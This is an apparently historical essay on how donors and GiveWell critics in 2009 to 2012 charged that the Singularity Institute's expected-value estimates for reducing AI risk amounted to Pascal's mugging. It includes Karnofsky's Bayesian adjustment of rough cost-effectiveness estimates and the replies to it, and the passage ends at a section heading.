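The line came up on LessWrong in 2014, in a discussion of overconfident claims about charity. Many other claims fit that description. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer had said that $200 could save a life, which is about a twentieth of GiveWell's 2026 figure for the Congo. That same year GiveWell had expected the health charity VillageReach to save lives for under $1,000 each, and had called its assumptions conservative. Later evidence corrected both figures, but nothing comparable could be gathered for Salamon's, so nobody can say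 how far off it was.

Her defenders argued that Kruel had misrepresented her. They said the talk had estimated the value of a good outcome from AI, and the institute pursued only one route to that outcome, so the estimate did not apply to a dollar given to the institute. They also said she had attached warnings to the number. Kruel's supporters replied that the number was on a slide and that she had plainly meant it.

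Kruel's supporters were more convincing on the first point. Salamon had asked the audience to fund the institute, and in her answer to the reader with $1,000 she named it and gave the same estimate of eight lives per dollar for donations to it. Kruel misquoted Salamon but conveyed her meaning correctly. The defenders were more convincing about the warnings, which a one-line quotation omits, but they had to make an exception for Salamon's remark that the bargain seemed robust.

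Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director at the time, took a position between the two. He thought that the bare number left out important context and that the estimate was much less robust than Salamon had claimed. When someone asked whether it was the institute's official position, he answered that the institute had no official positions on research questions, only staff with opinions.

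Salamon then joined the discussion and agreed with him. She wrote that the issue seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009, and that her estimate of what a donation achieves was "lower (though still high)". She would no longer call any particular calculation robust, and she did not offer a new figure.

One critic thought the exact number didn't matter. He called the talk a travesty of a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a chain of guessed factors, because Salamon had multiplied invented numbers to get a result that suited her employer. This is a fair description of the risk. A physicist who estimates the number of piano tuners in Chicago can check the answer in a directory and learn how good her guesses are. Salamon could not check the 40% or the 30% against anything, and her employer stood to gain if they were high. But the complaint is about unsupported numbers and has little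 to do with tiny probabilities, since it would apply just as well if all the numbers had been close to 100%.

### Ten to the eighteenth lives for a dollar a year

In 2010, a LessWrong commenter arrived at a far more extreme figure, calculating that giving the institute one dollar a year would save an expected 10¹⁸ lives even if the chance of anyone ever building a human-level AI were only one in a billion.

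He thought the chance was higher than this, but he deliberately chose numbers orders of magnitude worse for his case than his real estimates, to show that his conclusion would still hold. This is usually a good way to argue. Engineers do something similar when they design a bridge for ten times the expected load.

The much lower probability changed the argument. If the first 80% in Salamon's chain becomes one in a billion and everything else stays the same, her estimate falls from eight lives per dollar to one life per $100 million, and no donor should be interested. The commenter's result is 10²⁶ times higher because he counted the people who might live in the future if humanity settles the universe. His own view may have rested on a substantial probability, but the calculation he published combined a negligible probability with an astronomical payoff, and a reader promptly called it Pascal's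 mugging.

Another reader objected that he had given people living a hundred generations from now the same weight as people alive today. Someone tested the effect of discounting future lives by 5% a year for 300 years. This divides their value by 2.3 million but still leaves about 4 × 10¹¹ lives per dollar, some 60 times the world's population. The objector considered 5% far too steep, because it cuts the value of lives in the next generation to about a quarter.

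He had a better objection in the calculation's definition of a saved life, which treats someone who would otherwise never be born as equivalent to someone who would otherwise die. Anyone who rejects that equivalence can exclude nearly all of the 10¹⁸ lives without choosing a discount rate. The objection does not apply to Salamon's figure, because she counted only people who were already alive.

A third reader jokingly made up a story in which the institute distracts conscientious researchers with moral questions, so an unscrupulous company builds the first AI. The story raised the same difficulty as the clean and messy worlds. If the stakes are so large that a one-in-a-billion chance of helping is worth 10¹⁸ lives in expectation, then even a slight chance of doing harm is an enormous expected loss.

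### The "Safety Culture" model

In 2011 the institute held a one-week workshop called the Rationality Minicamp. A few participants spent an evening estimating how much a dollar could reduce the risk from AI, and one of them posted the result on LessWrong. Their idea was to pay for good research papers on AI safety, so that more researchers would take the subject seriously.

They assumed that one researcher, drawn at random from the whole field, will have the insight that makes AI possible, and that humanity survives if and only if that person takes safety seriously. Let A be the risk from AI, R the fraction of researchers whom 100 good papers would convince, and C the cost of a paper. Then

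reduction in risk per dollar = (A × R) / (100 × C).

They put A at 10%, R at 30% and C at $100,000, about the cost of a graduate student for a year. This gives a risk reduction of 0.03 divided by 10 million, or 3 × 10⁻⁹, per dollar. The post multiplies this by 7 billion people and reports a little over two expected lives per dollar, but the correct product is 21. The totals give the same figure, since a hundred papers cost $10 million and lower the risk by three percentage points, which saves 210 million expected lives.

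So this model also has a total probability of a few per cent and a probability per dollar of a few in a billion, and it too counts only people alive today. The result was so large that the author was "instantly suspicious" and looked for omissions. He concluded that the plan was an extraordinarily good deal unless there was a further penalty of at least a thousandfold, and he couldn't find one. With the arithmetic corrected, even a thousandfold penalty leaves a cost of about $48 per life.

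Other people quickly found omissions in the estimate. Yudkowsky objected that concern about safety does not produce a safe AI. The researcher who would otherwise have built the first AI might have to abandon a favourite design and start again with different methods, and might not be good enough to succeed. Getting researchers to give up their best idea is harder than getting them to say they are concerned. Another commenter proposed putting the missing factor of a thousand at this step. He argued that laboratories know how to contain a toxic chemical because they understand it, and that nobody understood a general AI in that way.

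A workshop attendee pointed out a bias in the random draw. Safety takes time, so when companies or armies compete, the careless ones are more likely to finish first. Another comment clarified that a couple of participants had drafted the model and that the institute did not endorse it.

Several of these objections concern the form of the model and push the estimate in the same direction. One reader concluded that intelligent people in a setting devoted to careful reasoning had examined a simple model, missed its main errors, and might be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The tenfold multiplication error supports his conclusion. The post's author still took the result as a reason to write about AI safety and to donate to the institute if he ever became rich.

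### What the institute's fundraisers asked for

None of this was official fundraising, and no other Summit talk seems to have estimated the cost of saving a life. MIRI lists nearly 150 Summit talks and panels from 2006 to 2012, and Salamon's closing talk is the only one whose title mentions a calculation. The institute's own appeals in the two years after her talk used different arguments.

*Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, an appeal from the winter of 2010 to 2011, opens with the question of whether the reader is interested in "maximizing the future expected benefit to humanity per charitable dollar". It uses the language of expected value but gives no estimate. It then says that machines smarter than people could transform the world for better or worse, and lists the institute's researchers, presentations and conference. Jaan Tallinn, one of the two donors who offered to match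 gifts, expressed no doubt in his statement for the appeal. He wrote that people would hand over their position as the most intelligent species "this century" and would have only one chance to get the transition right.

At Salamon's rate, the $250,000 that the challenge could raise would have saved two million lives. The appeal does not mention this figure, though a fundraiser who believed it and wanted to use it could have included it.

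The institute's supporters used numbers more freely. One donor gave $2,700, the entire balance of his bank account, which started a debate about whether this was rational. A commenter valued the gift at 27 units of good and the hardship of losing a job without savings at minus 300, and put the chance of that hardship at 3%, which left the gift ahead by about 17 units. Others replied that the commenter's choice of values had determined the result. The donor turned out to have investments, a secure job and relatives who would help him.

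*The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) based its case on progress in AI and at the institute. IBM's computer Watson had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February, and the institute had published seven papers since the start of 2010. The appeal also quoted Peter Thiel, who called the institute "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy" in which a little money could make a big difference. The figure of eight lives per dollar came up only in the comments, where a reader quoted Salamon's talk. Peter Wildeford, another reader, replied that this was "an awful, awful lot" and that he would give to the institute if it was true. Someone else thought a rough calculation with such a result was probably wrong.

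The last appeal of 2011, which Louie (2011) posted on LessWrong, repeated Tallinn's remark about having only one shot. The institute had been asking for donations for a decade by then, but the plans it listed for the next year still included writing the full case for them, in a well-researched document arguing that existential risk reduction was the best use of charitable money.

The institute did not argue in any of the three appeals that a small probability is enough. The appeals give no probabilities and no number of lives, and they leave the impression that smarter-than-human AI is coming and that the institute can affect the result. That makes them poor evidence for the charge of Pascal's mugging. But donors also could not learn from the institute's fundraising the number they most needed, which was whether it put its chance of success at 7% or at one in a million. For that they had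 to rely on Salamon's talk or on what supporters wrote on LessWrong.

Yudkowsky told an interviewer that saving the world through AI research could not compete with a charity for cute kittens with rare diseases unless people first understood ideas such as marginal expected utility, the expected good that one more unit of money or effort does. He said the institute had grown faster since he began teaching these basics. Readers who had learned them would naturally do the multiplication that the appeals left out.

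Karnofsky was among those who replied to the appeal at the end of 2011. He had already published objections to giving on the basis of rough expected-value estimates, and he thought Louie had mischaracterised them. He wrote that someone averse to arguments resembling Pascal's mugging could still support charities that work on existential risk, and that important members of the institute's staff appeared to share this aversion.

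## Donors and GiveWell make the charge, 2010 to 2011

Karnofsky had been comparing the case for existential risk charities to Pascal's mugging since August 2010, when he used the phrase in the comments under GiveWell's post on the Singularity Summit. In the post itself, two months earlier, he had written that AI carried enormous risks and enormous possible benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he did not think donating to the institute was a good use of money.

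### One vote in ten million

A reader, Paul Crowley, asked whether a donor who cares about total well-being could ever do better by helping people alive today than by reducing existential risk even slightly. Another reader, Ian Turner, answered that this depended on whether the donor could be confident that the charity was effective, because a charity that tries to prevent extinction might cause it. Crowley replied that the donor didn't need to be confident, because the charity only had to reduce the risk on average, after the donor allowed for the chance that it made things worse.

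Karnofsky agreed with Crowley's claim as stated, but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the usual conclusion that existential risk charities are the best ones to support. He had discussed many such projects and was not convinced that any had a non-negligible effect on humanity's chances of survival. To count as non-negligible, a project had to do more for survival than everyday good works do by adding to humanity's resources and skills. It also had to be promising enough that funding it would not mean falling for Pascal's mugging. He thought a project that lowered the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would deserve a lot of investment.

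He also complained that most of the arguments were "non-contingent", meaning they would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or the people running it. The case for bed nets is contingent because it weakens wherever mosquitoes become resistant to the insecticide. The argument that any chance of saving 10³⁰ future lives is worth paying for does not depend on what the charity does, so nothing anyone learns about the charity can weaken it.

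Nick Beckstead, then a graduate student in philosophy, shared some of these worries but thought that small chances were often just a result of many people working together. He compared existential risk to voting. In some swing states, one vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. If the result would significantly affect the lives of 10 million people, a vote there affects one of them on average, which may be worth a few minutes. The voter might have better things to do, but nobody would call voting a Pascal's mugging.

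Beckstead then applied this reasoning to extinction. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives, counting only people already alive, and he thought this mattered more than a good election result. A 1 in 10 million chance of achieving it should therefore not count as a mugging either. That equals lowering the risk by one in a billion (10⁻⁷ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹). He could not show that a lifetime of effective donations would do this much, but he found it plausible.

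Beckstead's claim was very modest compared with Salamon's. One in a billion is roughly the reduction in risk she estimated in 2009 for a single dollar. With 7 billion people alive, that reduction would save seven lives on average. Bed nets would save as many for about $29,000, at GiveWell's 2026 figure for the Congo. So even if Beckstead was right, a donor who wanted to save people now alive would probably do better with nets. He acknowledged that other things might have a higher expected return.

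He also conceded that the analogy was imperfect, because many people vote but few were working on existential risk, although this might give each of them more influence. If the number of people cooperating matters, he wrote, supporters of existential risk charities were possibly falling for a mugging after all. The number does matter if a small group is much less likely to succeed. A voter has a tiny share in choosing a president, which is certain to happen, while a donor to a small research field may have a tiny share in an effort that has almost no chance of working.

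Karnofsky replied that low probabilities alone did not bother him. For example, if he was very sure that a danger had one chance in a billion of killing a billion people early, he would spend money to prevent it. He called something a Pascal's mugging when he had no sense of an event's probability except that it seemed very unlikely, but the stakes were so large that he seemed obliged to invest. His example was a "story someone told me with no serious empirical grounding". He felt unable to assign such events a probability low enough to justify refusing, even though investing would be foolish.

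By this definition, whether an argument is a mugging depends on whether anyone has grounds for its probability estimate. The payoff does not have to grow faster than its probability shrinks, as it does in Yudkowsky's puzzle. Voting is not a mugging because researchers can estimate the chance of a tied election from polls and past results. Beckstead was therefore using his analogy to answer an objection to small probabilities that Karnofsky did not hold.

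Beckstead then argued that a person who cannot name an exact probability may still be sure that it is above some level. He did not know how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he would put the odds at one in a thousand or higher. He thought people could set similar minimums for many existential risks, and that if they could reduce those risks even slightly, the comparison with a mugging would fail. He added that ignoring the risks was also a choice, and could be a big mistake.

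This argument works better for the danger than for the remedy, because someone can be sure that AI has at least a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe and still have no idea whether a particular nonprofit can prevent it. Karnofsky's doubts were about the nonprofit. He answered that he was not comfortable putting the institute's chance of success above any threshold, even 10 to the power of minus 3^^^^3, and would go higher only because he doubted that a human brain could assign so low a probability to anything vaguely defined. Karnofsky wrote that "different conclusions follow" if Beckstead was confident that the chance exceeded 0.01%.

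A chance of 0.01% is 700 times smaller than Salamon's 7%, so if Karnofsky had believed her estimate, he would not have objected to it as a mugging. His own position was also open to criticism, because he was sure, before he had any estimate of the odds, that investing would be foolish. Yudkowsky had told readers in 2007 that a reasoner has to calculate a probability rather than pick a convenient one.

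### Transparency and the demand to multiply

Similar arguments broke out on LessWrong the same month. Jonah Sinick, who posted there as multifoliaterose and had also joined the discussion at GiveWell, wrote several posts criticising the institute. He accepted the argument from astronomical waste and thought that reducing existential risk was ultimately more important than aid to poor countries, but he complained that the institute was not transparent or accountable enough for a donor to trust it.

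Sinick began with incentives, arguing that a company loses customers if it makes bad products, but the people a charity is supposed to help usually cannot tell donors when it is failing. He quoted Dario Amodei, a GiveWell supporter who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that people should expect complex undertakings to go wrong by default and that this problem is especially bad in charity. Sinick concluded that donors should assume the worst about a charity they cannot check. He recommended putting the money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds donations until the donor chooses a recipient, and waiting for a better existential risk charity.

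At first Sinick also recommended the health charities VillageReach and Stop TB, even to donors who cared mainly about the far future. A commenter pointed out that this did not follow. If the institute was making extinction more likely, such donors would do better to burn their cash than to donate it there, but that was no reason to give to VillageReach. If the institute was helping, it was more natural to compare it with other organisations that worked on existential risk. Sinick agreed and removed the recommendation.

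Yudkowsky replied that he had difficulty taking the criticism seriously. He wrote that a donor should bet on the actual odds, not on the worst case. He also said the institute had become more transparent under Vassar but would never satisfy someone determined to argue against it. He did not argue that a tiny chance of success would be enough. His tone put off one monthly donor more than Sinick's criticisms had, and the donor wrote that the reply was the most persuasive reason yet to stop giving.

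Other supporters relied much more heavily on the size of the stakes. One told Sinick to estimate how many lives the institute and VillageReach had each saved, using pessimistic figures for the institute and optimistic ones for VillageReach if he liked, and then to multiply. Another replied with the calculation that gave 10¹⁸ lives for a dollar a year. This supporter deliberately chose unfavourable assumptions, including that the institute was a thousand times less accountable than VillageReach, that this made it a million times less effective than it could be, and that even the best charity in the field could lower the risk by only one part in a billion.

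The reader who called this Pascal's mugging added that people who make up the numbers can get any result they like. The calculation is also an example of what Karnofsky disliked about non-contingent arguments. Sinick had argued that the institute was unaccountable. The commenter granted this and applied a millionfold penalty for it, but still reached the same conclusion, because the stakes in the calculation were so large that no realistic fact about the institute's management could have changed the answer.

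One supporter made a better point without using any numbers. A tuberculosis charity can count the cases it prevents, but nobody could have measured the Manhattan Project in "cities destroyed per year" while it was going on. Donors can't fairly ask for final results from unfinished research, but they can ask for intermediate ones, such as the working reactor the Manhattan Project had more than two years before it had a bomb.

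Sinick offered to give the institute $2,000 if it earned a two-star rating from GiveWell within a year. Someone replying for the institute said it wanted GiveWell's approval, but warned that GiveWell did not know how to evaluate work on existential risk objectively and that the institute didn't either, "at least not directly". This admission supported Karnofsky's complaint that nobody had good grounds for the probabilities.

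In February 2014 Sinick added a note to his post. He wrote that he had not explained his thinking in enough detail, that the post had been needlessly negative, and that the institute had changed so much since 2010 that his criticisms no longer applied.

### Small chances of harm

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion accepted, for the sake of argument, that tiny chances of enormous outcomes should count, but objected that a consistent donor then has to count all of them. The institute might have a tiny chance of making the decisive contribution to humanity's survival, but it might also have a tiny chance of ruining everything, for example by persuading researchers to abandon a fruitful approach. Other charities have such chances too, because a child saved from disease might grow up to make a critical scientific discovery or help to keep the peace. The commenter concluded that a full accounting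 "does actually reduce to normality", and that donors should reject the mugging.

Another commenter gave more ordinary reasons to think that other good works affect existential risk. Political instability may drive groups to race for dangerous technology, and people may make wiser decisions when their lives are going well. The commenter conceded that developing technology safely matters more than developing it fast, as Bostrom concluded in *Astronomical Waste*.

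The objection is right that donors have to count harm, but they can't assume that the harms and benefits cancel. Suppose a donation has three chances in 10²⁰ of saving 10³⁰ future lives and two chances in 10²⁰ of destroying them. The expected gain is ten billion lives. If the probabilities are swapped, the expected loss is ten billion lives. The donor needs to know which case is true, but nobody can tell them apart. Yudkowsky had made the same point about the stranger's threat in 2007.

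So a donor who takes the objection seriously ends up not knowing what to do, rather than returning to normal. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a tiny probability, but much less so for an estimate like Salamon's. If current work has a 7% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1% chance of causing one, the benefits are clearly larger, but it is hard to find evidence for either figure.

### Asking for the calculation

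In another LessWrong discussion in 2010, a reader asked for that evidence because people were giving the institute much of their money and some visitors had reportedly had nightmares about AI. The reader wanted to see the variables, the data and the formula, as in an analysis of the risk from asteroids.

The answers explained why nobody could meet that standard for AI. Asteroids follow well-understood laws of motion, and the Moon's craters show how often they have hit it. But nobody had built a machine with human-level intelligence and access to its own program, so there was no record to consult, and by the time there was one it might be too late. One commenter offered a rough calculation anyway. Assuming a 1% risk of extinction from AI within a century, and that $10 million a year would reduce that risk by a tenth, the commenter estimated that $1 billion would save about a million lives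 at $1,000 each. But a tenth of 1% of 7 billion people is seven million, so the cost on these assumptions is about $140 per life.

The reader was unimpressed by the size of the answer, objected to the "let's assume X" attitude, and saw no reason to believe the 1%. The reader suggested that someone could write a thousand posts about how the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the world, and then argue that the stakes outweighed the low probability. The comparison was unfair in one respect, because physicists had evidence that the Collider was safe (particles in nature collide at far higher energies), and no comparable evidence existed for AI. But the lack of such evidence was not a reason to put the danger at 1%.

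The commenter then argued that refusing to assume a number amounts to assuming zero, which is also a guess. The commenter said each person should start from their own prior, adjust it for the arguments they have heard, and act on the result. The reader welcomed this explanation, wondered why it had taken so long to arrive, and asked the institute to publish an introductory paper with the whole procedure and its references. This was a reasonable compromise because critics would have known which numbers to dispute, even though the paper would not have made the probabilities reliable.

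### The interview of February 2011

Karnofsky raised his objection with the institute's staff in February 2011. According to his notes, he told them he accepted many of their most controversial views, including that unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a Friendly AI, if someone could build it first, would be astronomically beneficial. He doubted, however, that the group's work would help. He gave his own intuition little weight because he knew little about AI research, but he had noticed that the people best placed to judge the work mostly ignored it or shared his doubts.

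Karnofsky wanted to see achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as patents, publications or successful products, and suggested that people with rare insight into AI should be able to improve speech recognition or translation software. The staff replied that they were trying to publish more, but that releasing general knowledge about building AI could be dangerous and work against their mission. They also said that Jaan Tallinn had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to their ideas without finding one. Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might change his mind.

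He added that some people had told him none of this was necessary, because the project would be worthwhile even with an "infinitesimal probability of success". He called that argument a Pascal's mugging and said he would not endorse the institute unless it had a credible team and a workable approach as well as an enormous goal. The staff agreed with him, saying "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't".

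They had an obvious motive to agree with a charity evaluator whose approval they wanted. But their answer fits Yudkowsky's reply to Sinick and the institute's appeals from the period, in which it never argued that a tiny chance was enough. The supporters who had told Sinick to multiply are good examples of the "others".

### Steinhardt on eight lives per dollar

The dispute resumed that summer in the comments on the institute's fundraising appeal, after a reader quoted Salamon's figure of eight lives saved per dollar. (That is about 33,000 times GiveWell's 2026 estimate for bed nets in the Congo.) Jacob Steinhardt, who later became a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gave two reasons to distrust the figure. First, a sensible prior puts a low probability on any charity saving that many lives per dollar, so the claim needs a lot of evidence to be believable. Second, believing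 sketchy arguments for extreme conclusions works out badly as a general policy, so someone would have to explain why this argument was different.

One reply was that estimates are the best anyone has, and that "you can't appeal to Nature" for failing to give a rigorous enough warning. It was also argued that any single attempt at a huge and uncertain problem might fail, but making no attempt is guaranteed not to help. Steinhardt answered that he would gladly take such gambles if there were many of them, since some would then succeed. But he saw only a handful of programmes that might each reduce existential risk slightly, and he guessed that all of them together, even with unlimited funding, would reduce it by about 1%.

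Steinhardt admitted that he was confused about how to reason from there. One person can change the risk only slightly, but he felt differently about contributing to a collective effort that could reduce it a lot than to one that could not. Beckstead had run into the same difficulty a year earlier. Steinhardt also thought his 1% figure could easily be a gross overestimate, because people are very bad at estimating small probabilities. He thought 5% was starting to be large enough for people to judge a little better.

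The possible error matters a great deal. If all the work on existential risk could lower that risk by one percentage point, it would save 70 million expected lives among people now alive. Saving that many with bed nets at the Congo price would cost about $287 billion. If the work could lower the risk by only one chance in a million, it would save 7,000 expected lives, which nets could save for about $29 million. Someone with only a vague feeling that success is unlikely can't easily say which figure is closer, so they can't use that feeling to decide whether to fund the work.

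Another commenter challenged Steinhardt's prior. They could imagine many possible worlds in which a small amount of money has an apparently disproportionate effect, and did not find them especially unlikely. Steinhardt had said that no combination of programmes would cut the risk by more than 3%, and the commenter doubted that he was really 97% confident that people had so little control over the future. The challenge was a good one, because if Steinhardt gave even a one in ten chance that a serious effort could cut the risk by 30 percentage points, that possibility alone would add three points to his estimate. But the commenter did not claim that this favoured the institute in particular, and recommended only that Steinhardt keep looking for the best option in good faith.

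### Three complaints with one name

By this time people were using "Pascal's mugging" for several different complaints, any of which could apply to an argument without the others. Some meant that the probability of success was tiny. Karnofsky meant that nobody had any basis for estimating the probability. He and Sinick's defenders also objected to people using the size of the stakes to cut off questions about the charity.

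| Argument | Is the total probability tiny? | Is there evidence for it? | Do the stakes alone settle the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in a swing state | No, the electorate is sure to decide | Yes, from polls and past elections | No |
| Salamon's eight lives per dollar | No, 7% | Very little | No |
| 10¹⁸ lives for a dollar a year | Yes | No, the author chose it to be unfavourable | Yes |

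Salamon's entry in the last column is "no" because a low enough probability would change her conclusion. Dividing her 7% probability by a million would raise the cost of saving a life to about $125,000, far more than with bed nets. The same reduction would still leave the 10¹⁸ calculation at a trillion lives.

Each complaint needs a different answer. An estimate of 7% may change the mind of someone who thinks the probability is tiny, but someone who thinks it is ungrounded will ask where the 7% came from, and a more cautious 0.1% would need evidence too. Karnofsky was looking for evidence when he asked for patents, publications and products. Such achievements would have shown that the staff were capable, which bears on whether they could succeed, but a good translation program would be weak evidence about whether anyone can make a superintelligent machine safe.

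Another problem with using the stakes to end the discussion is that the argument supports every existential risk charity equally. A donor who accepts that any chance of saving the future is worth paying for still has to choose between the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and a telescope that looks for asteroids. To choose well, the donor has to ask which is most likely to succeed, and that means asking all the questions about staff, plans and evidence that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

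## Karnofsky's Bayesian argument and the replies to it, 2011 to 2013

In August 2011 Karnofsky put his objection into mathematical form in an essay on GiveWell's blog, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. A year earlier he had used the term "Pascal's mugging" for cases where nobody had grounds for estimating a probability but the stakes seemed to compel action. He now argued that correct reasoning gives such claims very little weight, and that a claim without good evidence is worth less the larger its supposed payoff.

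Karnofsky accepted expected value itself but objected to donors who multiply several rough guesses, treat the product as a charity's expected value and rank charities by it. Suppose a passer-by can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If she compares only the two estimates, she lets the child drown. Ranking charities this way also gives them a reason to withhold their results, which may show that they achieve less than the theoretical estimate.

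### From beer ratings to charities

His simplest example was a choice between two restaurants on the review website Yelp. One has three reviews that average five stars, and the other has 200 reviews that average 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, builds this caution into its scores by adding ten imaginary average reviews to each beer's real ones:

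score = (v × R + 10 × 3.66) / (v + 10)

Here v is the number of real reviews, R is their average, and 3.66 is the average for all beers on the site. A beer with one five-star review scores 3.78, one with ten scores 4.33, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. The same formula would give the restaurant with three reviews 3.97 and the one with 200 reviews 4.70.

The imaginary reviews are a prior, and real reviews gradually outweigh them. Karnofsky noted that BeerAdvocate gave no reason for adding ten rather than one or a hundred. He believed that the site had once added more, and that lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones at the top of the list when it reduced the number. Choosing a prior for charities is harder, because BeerAdvocate knows the average score of its beers. It is not obvious whether a donor should compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities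 or with all charities, and nobody knows the average for any of these groups.

### The adjusted value of an estimate

A charity estimate has no review count, so the weights must be set another way. Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei to work out the mathematics for a case where both the prior and the estimate's error follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

The prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Zero stands for what an average action achieves, not for achieving nothing, and about 16% of actions do better than 1. Someone then estimates the value of a particular action as x, with an error whose standard deviation is s. Bayes's rule gives an average of the two means, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The prior therefore gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/s²:

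adjusted value = (1 × 0 + (1/s²) × x) / (1 + 1/s²) = x / (s² + 1)

If the estimate is 10 and the error is 0.1, the adjusted value is 9.9, so the donor can take the estimate almost literally. If the error is 1, the prior and the estimate are equally reliable, so the adjusted value is halfway between them, at 5. If the error is 10, the adjusted value is about 0.1, barely better than average.

Karnofsky applied the formula to a mugger by assuming the estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be zero or twice the amount claimed. An estimate of X then has an error of X and an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1). He compared this with the common reply to sceptics that even if an estimate is 99.99% likely to be completely wrong, one ten-thousandth of an enormous number is still enormous.

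| Claimed value X | Adjusted value, X/(X² + 1) | Value after a flat 99.99% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | about 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | about 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.000001 | 100 |

The flat discount reduces small claims more than the formula does, but it is far too lenient on large ones. A mugger can overcome any fixed discount by naming a bigger number. Under the formula, however, multiplying his claim by ten cuts the weight on it by a factor of about a hundred, so its adjusted value falls by a factor of about ten.

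This happens because a vaguer estimate contains less information. A donor learns something from an estimate that the true value probably lies between 0 and 2. But if the value could lie anywhere between 0 and 2 million, an ordinary value near 0 fits the estimate nearly as well as a million does, so the donor has little reason to abandon the prior. Karnofsky thought this matched common sense, because he would worry more about a stranger who threatened to harm one person than about one who threatened to harm 3^^^3 people.

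The conclusion depends on the assumption that the error grows in proportion to the claim. The philosopher Toby Ord doubted that it should grow so fast, and suggested an error of X/2 or √X instead. With X/2, the adjusted value rises to 1 when X is 2 and then falls, so beyond that point larger claims are still worth less. With √X, the adjusted value is X/(X + 1), which keeps rising towards 1, so a larger claim is never worth less, but no claim is worth more than one standard deviation. Karnofsky replied that with a proportional error, the chance that the true value is zero or less is the same for every estimate, which seemed right to him for back-of-the-envelope calculations.

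Another reader, Ron Noble, noticed that under this assumption a donor who raises their estimate of a charity must also give it a greater chance of being the worst charity ever, because a normal distribution, or bell curve, spreads equally in both directions. Karnofsky agreed, but replied that this was not true of a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve and the value itself cannot be negative. That answers Noble's objection, but a distribution without negative values leaves out the possibility that a charity does harm, which Karnofsky thought the Singularity Institute might do.

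### Better evidence instead of bigger numbers

The formula also implies that more independent estimates could persuade a sceptic. In November 2011, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* extended it to a charity with K independent estimates, all equally rough and all giving the same value X. The variance of the combined error is then X²/K, and the adjusted value is KX/(X² + K), which rises towards X as K grows.

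One rough estimate can raise the adjusted value to at most 0.5, four can raise it to at most 1, and a hundred to at most 5. If every estimate is 10, the adjusted value is 0.1 with one estimate, about 0.4 with four, and 5 with a hundred. A charity whose first estimate is already high therefore gains more from a second, unrelated line of evidence than from a higher estimate.

The estimates have to be independent, and Karnofsky thought formal calculations rarely are, because they tend to share data and assumptions. Repeating Salamon's multiplication with slightly different guesses would add almost nothing. He preferred to check a charity's story from different angles, as an investigative journalist would. This explains why he had asked the institute for achievements that outsiders could recognise, which would have been evidence from people who did not share its assumptions.

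### When the prior and the estimate hardly overlap

Karnofsky also posted the GiveWell essay on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky objected to one of its charts. The chart showed an estimate of 10 with an error of 1, which the formula adjusts to 5. Yudkowsky wrote that the prior and the evidence could not both be right. The prior makes a value near 10 very unlikely, the estimate makes a value near 0 very unlikely, and the compromise of 5 fits both poorly. He thought a sensible person would notice that something was wrong with the assumptions instead of averaging the prior and the estimate.

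The numbers support him. If the prior and the stated error are both correct, estimates vary around 0 with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. An estimate of 10 is then about seven standard deviations from 0, which would happen about once in a trillion estimates. A donor who sees such an estimate should conclude that the prior is too narrow or the estimate is less reliable than it looks.

Another commenter replied that the charts were artificial examples, meant to show the effect of the adjustment. Yudkowsky's objection also doesn't apply to the formula's handling of muggers. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10, or of a million with an error of a million, is only about one standard deviation out, so nothing looks wrong. The problem in those cases is that the prior alone nearly rules out the claim.

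### What a bell curve would have ruled out

Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with the institute, made that case in the comments on GiveWell's follow-up essay. Under a normal prior, about one charity in tens of thousands is more than four standard deviations above the median, and one in hundreds of billions more than seven. But vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. No trial result could convince someone who held a normal prior of this, because a hoax or a systematic error would always be more likely. They would also have to deny that smallpox vaccination, or the agronomist Norman Borlaug's work on high-yield crops, did far more good than ordinary charity.

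Shulman then used what he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument" to derive an absurd conclusion about the future. Over a couple of decades, astronomers tracked 90% of the asteroids large enough to cause a catastrophe like the one that killed the dinosaurs, at a cost of a few million dollars a year. If humanity has a long and populous future, that programme was immensely cost-effective. But a normal prior, and to a lesser extent a log-normal one, makes it practically impossible for a charity to be that cost-effective. Someone who holds such a prior must therefore conclude that humanity almost certainly has no such future, which nobody should be able to learn just by thinking about charities.

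Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior over lives saved was not literally reasonable. He had chosen it to make the mathematics easy, and he thought a log-normal prior was defensible. He wrote that all models are simplifications and that nobody had offered a better one that led to different conclusions. He guessed that the key question was whether the probability of achieving at least X falls faster than X rises. If it does, his conclusions should hold; otherwise, there will be "major strange and problematic implications". He added that he had not proved this.

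Shulman's historical examples are weaker evidence than they appear. Nick Beckstead pointed out in 2013 that the prior could describe what a well-informed donor should have expected at the time, not what happened. A few shares rose a thousandfold, but that does not prove that investors could have picked them. Smallpox vaccination passes this stricter test better than most successes, since doctors had long known that the vaccine worked. In any case, a prior is too narrow if no amount of evidence about smallpox could overturn it.

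### The review of May 2012

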